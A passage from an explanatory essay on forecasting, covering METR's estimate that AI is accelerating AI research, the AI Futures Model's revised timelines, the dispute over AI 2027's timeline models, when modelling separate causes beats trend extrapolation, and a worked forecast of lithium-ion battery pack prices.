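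That result depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices give a speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, which leaves algorithms as the only possible cause in the worked example. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though AI systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

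Outsiders can't check that attribution because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company told METR were meant to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a forecaster would need for the second and fourth steps. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

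If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and the numbers from the worked example give a similar result:

1. Effective compute grows at a log rate of 3.04 a year, of which computation supplies 1.25 and algorithms 1.79.
2. Doubling the total to 6.09 without more computation requires 4.84 from algorithms, which is 2.7 times their old rate.
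3. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't increase, labour must rise by the square of 2.7, or about 7-fold.

Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 for the last figure and raises it to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, but people often misjudge their own productivity. The necessary increase is also sensitive to the weight on labour, a. It is about 4-fold with a = 0.7 and 27-fold with a = 0.3.

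### The AI Futures Model and its revision

The AI Futures Project built the best-known forecast that includes this whole loop. Its AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for uncertain quantities. In each simulation, automating research changes the rate of progress. The project uses the model to forecast the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones.

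Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold (80% of the doubling in log terms is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

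They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and by extending several trends as a comparison:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
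| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters on the team now expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Filtering is a standard way to update a forecast, but it works well only if the model was already roughly right. When fewer than 4% of simulations match an observation, the ones that do may match it for the wrong reasons. The filtered date also moved later when Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. They looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The dates in the table are not four independent confirmations, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic. The team's largest single reason for changing its mind was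 METR's report, whose key evidence is secret.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but thinks this feedback loop is far too weak to run away. Naam estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Naam argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace. Naam also relies on OpenAI's data from real research, where AI systems do much worse than on benchmarks, as in the comparison of time horizons described earlier.

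If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to r, the estimate puts r at about 0.1 to 0.2, whereas Eth and Davidson put it above 1. Such a large gap comes mostly from different choices about what to count as progress and effort. Returns look high when progress is measured by benchmark scores and effort by the number of researchers, but low when progress is measured by success at real research tasks and effort by the growing cost of computation.

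Naam published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's figures weaken that part of his case, at least for one company, but a doubled pace is compatible with diminishing returns. If AI suddenly made researchers productive enough to raise the rate of algorithmic progress 2.7-fold, and research effort then grew as it did before, the rate of progress would fall to 1.7 times its old level after six months and 1.3 times after a year, even with r = 2, because the easier ideas would run out sooner. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

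A sustained speed-up is therefore better evidence about the loop than a brief one. If AI leads a much larger share of research a year from now and capabilities still advance at only twice the old rate, Naam's account will look stronger. Eth and Davidson's account will look stronger if the rate of advance keeps rising without faster growth in computation.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying the best estimate of each cause gives a single number that looks more precise than it is. Suppose the yearly log growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms have standard errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is

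√(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.6²) = 0.64

The 95% range for growth in effective compute is then 6-fold to 74-fold a year. Knowing the growth in spending and hardware exactly would narrow the range only to 6.5-fold to 68-fold, so the forecaster should put most of the effort into measuring algorithmic progress.

That range would overstate the uncertainty about capability, because the time horizon's recent doubling time is easier to observe than the rate of algorithmic progress. A simulation should sample a doubling time and the three growth rates, then adjust the link between effective compute and capability so that each run reproduces the observed growth. Otherwise, many runs will start with capabilities growing at rates inconsistent with the data.

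The causes of growth can also weaken together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that spending stops growing and a 30% chance that algorithmic progress halves. Either change alone would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to about 5.7.

| Doubling time | If the two risks are independent | If both changes always happen together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 49% | 70% |
| 5.7 months | 42% | 0% |
| 10 months | 9% | 30% |

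The severe slowdown is more than three times as likely in the last column, although each change has the same chance in both columns. The true likelihood is probably between the two, because algorithmic research depends partly on computation and partly on ideas that money can't reliably buy.

Feedback adds a different kind of uncertainty, because a small change in r can turn a slowdown into explosive growth. Genewein and colleagues recommend running several models, tracking indicators such as algorithmic efficiency, and revising forecasts often. The forecaster should report the runs with r above 1 separately from those with r below 1, as with the exponential and logistic forecasts earlier.

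## When is a multi-factor analysis worth making?

A multi-factor analysis can be more accurate than a trend line only if it adds information that past values of the trend don't contain, such as a known limit or a planned change in policy. But it also adds estimates that may be wrong. Whether it is worth making depends mainly on how far ahead the forecast reaches, how the inputs are changing, and how well they have been measured.

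### When to model the causes

A multi-factor analysis is most clearly worth making for a long forecast from a short record. Under Farmer and Lafond's basic formula, if the record has five yearly changes and the forecast runs 20 years, 80% of the forecast variance comes from uncertainty about the underlying trend. Modelling the causes helps if their records are longer. METR's time horizons, for example, go back only to 2019, but records of computing prices go back more than a century.

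A forecaster should also look at the causes of growth if a main input is near a limit or has changed pace. Suppose a company's output has grown 12% a year, with 8% coming from hiring and the rest from higher output per worker. If the region has only enough qualified workers for the company to expand its workforce by 50%, output will stay on its old trend for a little over five years, and then growth will drop to just under 4%.

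Feedback is another reason to model causes separately, because its effect may be tiny in the past data and large later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI does a fraction f of research tasks very quickly and people do the rest. Research labour then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when half the tasks are automated and 100 when 99% are. A trend fitted while f rises from zero to a half contains little information about the speedup as f rises from a half to 99%.

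If a policy will act on one cause, the forecaster has to separate that cause from the others. In 2026 the average price of a battery pack rose 16% in North America and fell 4% in Europe, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Tariffs and the cost of moving production to the United States raised the North American price. A forecaster could not have estimated that effect from the trend in the global average.

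Finally, physics or cost sometimes sets a limit that a forecaster can use. An ordinary silicon solar cell cannot turn more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27%. If efficiency rose by 2% of its value each year, it would reach the limit in about four years. A forecaster who knows the limit can rule out the trend line beyond that point, at least until manufacturers add a second light-absorbing material, which raises the limit.

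### When to extend the trend

Over a short horizon, even a big change in an input has little time to affect growth. Suppose one cause supplies 10 percentage points of a 30% growth rate and gradually falls to zero over ten years. Next year's growth rate falls by only about one point, which most forecasters could not detect.

A multi-factor analysis is unnecessary when each factor grows at a steady rate. If spending grows 20% a year and efficiency grows 10%, their product grows 32% a year, and the forecaster can measure that rate directly from past output.

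Modeling causes separately can make a forecast worse if the causes are poorly measured. Suppose a forecaster knows total growth to within 5 percentage points, but knows the contribution of each of three causes only to within 10. If the contributions add and their errors are independent, summing them gives a total with an error of about 17 points. Constraining the parts to match the observed total, as in the AI forecast, avoids most of this error.

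A trend line also works well when growth comes from many small causes that offset one another. If 20 causes each contribute one percentage point and one stops, growth falls from 20% to 19%, and another cause may speed up. This doesn't apply if all 20 depend on the same budget or scarce material.

### Does complexity improve accuracy?

The broadest evidence against complicated forecasts is *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), which collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. Simple methods were more accurate than complex ones, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. For forecasts based on causes, simple methods did at least as well in 19 of 23 comparisons.

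Green and Armstrong define a simple method as one whose users can understand and explain it, however many variables it has, so a multi-factor analysis can qualify as well as a trend line. They count breaking a problem into parts as a way to simplify it, and recommend it when the parts respond to different forces, are easier to predict than the whole and have reliable data. In one study of traffic accidents, separate models for urban and other roads gave the more accurate forecast in 76% to 85% of 63 comparisons, depending on the error measure. Multiplying the parts together is riskier than adding them, because their errors multiply too.

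In election forecasting, for example, adding causes improved accuracy, but calculating elaborate weights for them did not. Nine statistical models of American presidential elections used 27 different causal variables between them. A model that included all 27 and weighted them equally had 48% less error than the typical original model.

The review has several weaknesses. Green and Armstrong call their assessments "crude", because the studies defined simplicity differently and the two of them judged which methods counted as complex. One team that studied neural networks disagreed with the review's interpretation of its results. The figure of 81 counts ties as well as wins. In the M3 competition, one of the largest tests included, the simple methods reduced errors by less than 1%.

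Complex methods have also done better since 2015. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the M4 forecasting competition in 2018, and methods that combine many decision trees led the M5 competition in 2020. But those methods learned from tens of thousands of similar series, and a technology forecaster often has one short record. Most of the competitions, like M3, covered only short horizons.

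*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), a companion review, advises forecasters to be conservative, which it defines as staying consistent with everything known about the situation. It reports that 102 of 105 experimental papers support its guidelines. A conservative forecaster who knows that an input is about to run out should not ignore that fact to keep the trend line simple. Together, the two reviews support using a short, understandable list of causes more strongly than they support using a trend alone or a large simulation.

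### The dispute over AI 2027's timeline models

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal criticized the forecasts behind the *AI 2027* scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecasters had estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. In one of their two models, they extrapolated METR's 80% time horizons, starting at 15 minutes. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

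Those doubling times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal reports that a reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 and a most likely date of 2026 for the superhuman coder. The measured abilities of current AI systems had surprisingly little influence on the forecast.

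The 10% figure had a lot of influence, but the original model treated it as exact. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Reduction per doubling | Months to a 1.5-month time horizon | Months to a 10-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
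| 15% | 24 | 28 |

With no reduction, a threshold 80 times higher takes 28 months longer to reach. With a 15% reduction, it takes only four months longer, so the two forecasters could disagree this much about what a superhuman coder needs and still give nearly the same date.

titotal also found that the models fitted the past poorly. Running one forecaster's assumptions backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. The same forecaster's own estimate of that speed-up was 3% to 30%. Two other curves, each with three adjustable numbers, both fitted METR's data closely. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months.

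The second model began with the date when AI systems would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The written forecast showed a logistic curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. The simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead of the dates from that curve.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, accepted several corrections and awarded titotal $500 for them. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model's typical path, and that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they defended modelling important influences that nobody has measured yet and adjusting the results by judgment. They also argued that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility, and that even someone confident that time horizons have no built-in tendency to accelerate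 should put the chance above 10%.

Their defence of the RE-Bench ceiling is convincing. A logistic fitted without outside information levelled off at about 0.5, although the human reference solutions score 1.0, so a reasoned guess was better than the fit. They also have a point about unmeasured influences, since leaving out feedback amounts to assuming it has no effect. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. The reply is weaker on the accelerating curve, which had a large effect on the dates but little evidence for its particular form.

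Publishing the code made the assumption easy to challenge. *The practical value of flawed models* had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero in an experiment with the simulation.

The forecasters later replaced the model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The criticised forecast may therefore prove more accurate than its replacement. That would be evidence for the forecasters' judgment but little evidence for the original model's curve, because the curve gave similar dates even from a starting point of 15 nanoseconds.

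### How a detailed model can hide a guess

A forecaster who splits a trend into several factors must choose between an exponential and a sigmoid for each one. Suppose she multiplies three factors and assumes that each will level off at four times its present value. The total then cannot grow more than 64-fold. If she assumes eight times instead, the limit is 512-fold. Even if she has measured all three factors carefully, her long-run forecast depends on where she guesses they will level off.

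The list of causes is also a guess. A model with a fixed list assumes that nothing new will contribute, as the two-part model of AI time horizons did when it forecast a plateau. Suppose a technology improves at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year, and two fifths of that rate comes from causes that nobody would have listed ten years earlier. A model limited to the known causes would forecast a 3.3-fold gain over the decade, when the real gain is 7.4-fold. An allowance for unknown causes, based on how much they contributed in the past, is crude but better than none, though it is also a mistake to assume that new causes will always arrive in time.

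Adding parameters can make these choices harder to find. METR (2026) warned in January that the AI Futures Model was highly sensitive to exactly how time horizons accelerate, and there is little data on this. The model has 33 parameters, and METR found that changing this one could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a version with only eight parameters, which gives a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. Its assumptions are easier to see, but several are still educated guesses. One is how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%. The guesses range from 4.5-fold to 67-fold, which would take about 7 and 20 months respectively at the growth rate assumed for early 2026. Kwa also thought the model probably couldn't be backtested, because AI had automated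 very little research before 2025.

A forecaster can check for a hidden guess by changing the data while keeping the assumptions fixed. If a thousandfold change in the starting value barely moves the forecast date, the date comes mostly from the assumed curve. She should then vary each curve and ceiling in turn, and publish the few that move the result most. If a factor has no data, she should publish the forecast both with and without it.

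### A procedure, applied to battery prices

The following procedure starts with the trend and adds causes only where they could change the answer:

1. Fit the trend and calculate its range.
2. List the main inputs and any limit on each.
3. Check whether a limit or a change of pace matters within the horizon.
4. Model only the inputs that pass this check.
5. Compare the result with the trend.
6. Explain any difference.
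7. Name an observation that would show which forecast is right.

Lithium-ion batteries make a good test because BloombergNEF has surveyed their prices since 2010. The forecast is for the average price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage for a complete pack in 2030 and 2035.

The trend comes from three published sources. White & Case (2019) reproduce yearly prices up to 2018, and McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, reports an inflation-adjusted fall from $1,474 in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Joule Post gives $117 for 2026 and restates the 2025 price as $111. In 2026 dollars, the price was about $1,515 in 2010 and $230 in 2018.

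The price fell by an average of 15% a year between 2010 and 2026. The yearly changes in log price had a standard deviation of roughly 0.14. Farmer and Lafond's method, with their allowance for correlated shocks, gives a central forecast of $62 for 2030, with a 95% range from $28 to $136. For 2035, it gives $28, with a 95% range from $7 to $110.

A backtest gives reason for caution. A forecast based only on prices up to 2018 would have put the 2025 price at $44 in 2026 dollars, with a range of $16 to $122. The actual price was $111, two and a half times the central forecast and near the top of the range.

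Several inputs could matter:

- The pace of improvement. The price fell by 21% a year until 2018 and by only 8% a year since then.
- Materials. 陆 (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, reports that lithium carbonate has fallen from a high of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. A battery with a lithium iron phosphate cathode, the cheapest common type, needs roughly 0.6 kg per kWh. The cost of that lithium has therefore fallen from about $18 to $7, so even free lithium would save only another $7.
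- The cheapest products. McKerracher puts the lowest prices seen in 2025 at $50 for a pack and $36 for the cells alone.
- Taxes and tariffs. China cut its export tax rebate on batteries from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will end it in January 2027. A consumption tax of 2% began in September 2026 and will double a year later.

The Chinese tax changes change prices by less than one or two years of decline would, so they hardly affect a forecast for 2035. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, quotes BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou making a similar point about policy and shortages over five or ten years. But a forecast for North America would need to include tariffs. Packs there cost 65% more than in China, a gap as large as six years of decline at the recent pace.

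The cost of materials doesn't obviously limit the average price by 2030. But the trend falls below the cheapest pack of 2025 in early 2032 and below the cheapest cells in 2034. For 2035, the forecaster should therefore model a floor as well as the slower pace:

price after t years = F + (117 − F)·e^(−kt)

F is the floor, and k is how fast the part of the price above it falls, estimated from 2018 to 2026. These figures don't include a published floor, so the table shows results for several. A floor of $40 is slightly above the price of the cheapest cells.

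| Forecast | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2010 | $62 | $28 |
| Pace since 2018, no floor | $83 | $55 |
| Pace since 2018, floor of $20 | $86 | $61 |
| Pace since 2018, floor of $40 | $89 | $68 |

All these prices are within the trend's range, but the last forecast for 2035 is more than twice the trend's central forecast. Of the $40 difference, $27 comes from the slower decline and $13 from the floor. The forecaster should therefore spend more time explaining why the decline slowed than refining the floor estimate.

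A floor alone cannot explain the slowdown. If the part of the price above the floor had fallen at a constant rate since 2010, the figures for 2010, 2018 and 2026 would imply a floor of $106, but the average pack in China already costs less than that, at $88. Temporary causes do not explain all of the slowdown either, because the price fell by an average of only 10% a year from 2018 to 2025, before it rose in 2026.

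Slower growth in production could partly explain why the price is falling more slowly. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by a fifth, a price decline of 21% a year requires a doubling about every 11 months, and a decline of 8% requires one every 2.6 years. The forecaster can compare those doubling times with factory output, and if they don't match, something other than the growth rate of production has changed.

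Considering the separate causes of battery pack prices gave a much closer forecast for 2026 than the long-run trend would have, but still got the direction wrong. BloombergNEF expected a 3% fall, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*. Its reasons, given in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), were that cheaper iron-based batteries would keep spreading while raw materials put some upward pressure on prices. Demand for grid storage batteries then exceeded expectations, and the average price rose 5%. The long-run trend would have given a fall of about 15%.

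It will take years to tell from the average price whether the $40 floor is right. In 2028 the average would be $85 on the trend and $101 with the floor, a difference smaller than two years of ordinary variation. The price of the cheapest packs is a better indicator. If it fell at the long-run rate, it would go from about $51 in 2025 to $32 in 2028, in 2026 dollars. If manufacturers can sell packs at that price without losing money, the $40 floor is wrong.

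A new chemistry could also lower the floor. Sodium-ion cells need no lithium, but in BloombergNEF's 2026 survey they cost $80 per kWh in China, compared with an average of $58 for lithium iron phosphate cells. A forecaster who expects sodium-ion cells to push prices below the floor before 2035 should first look for that gap to close.
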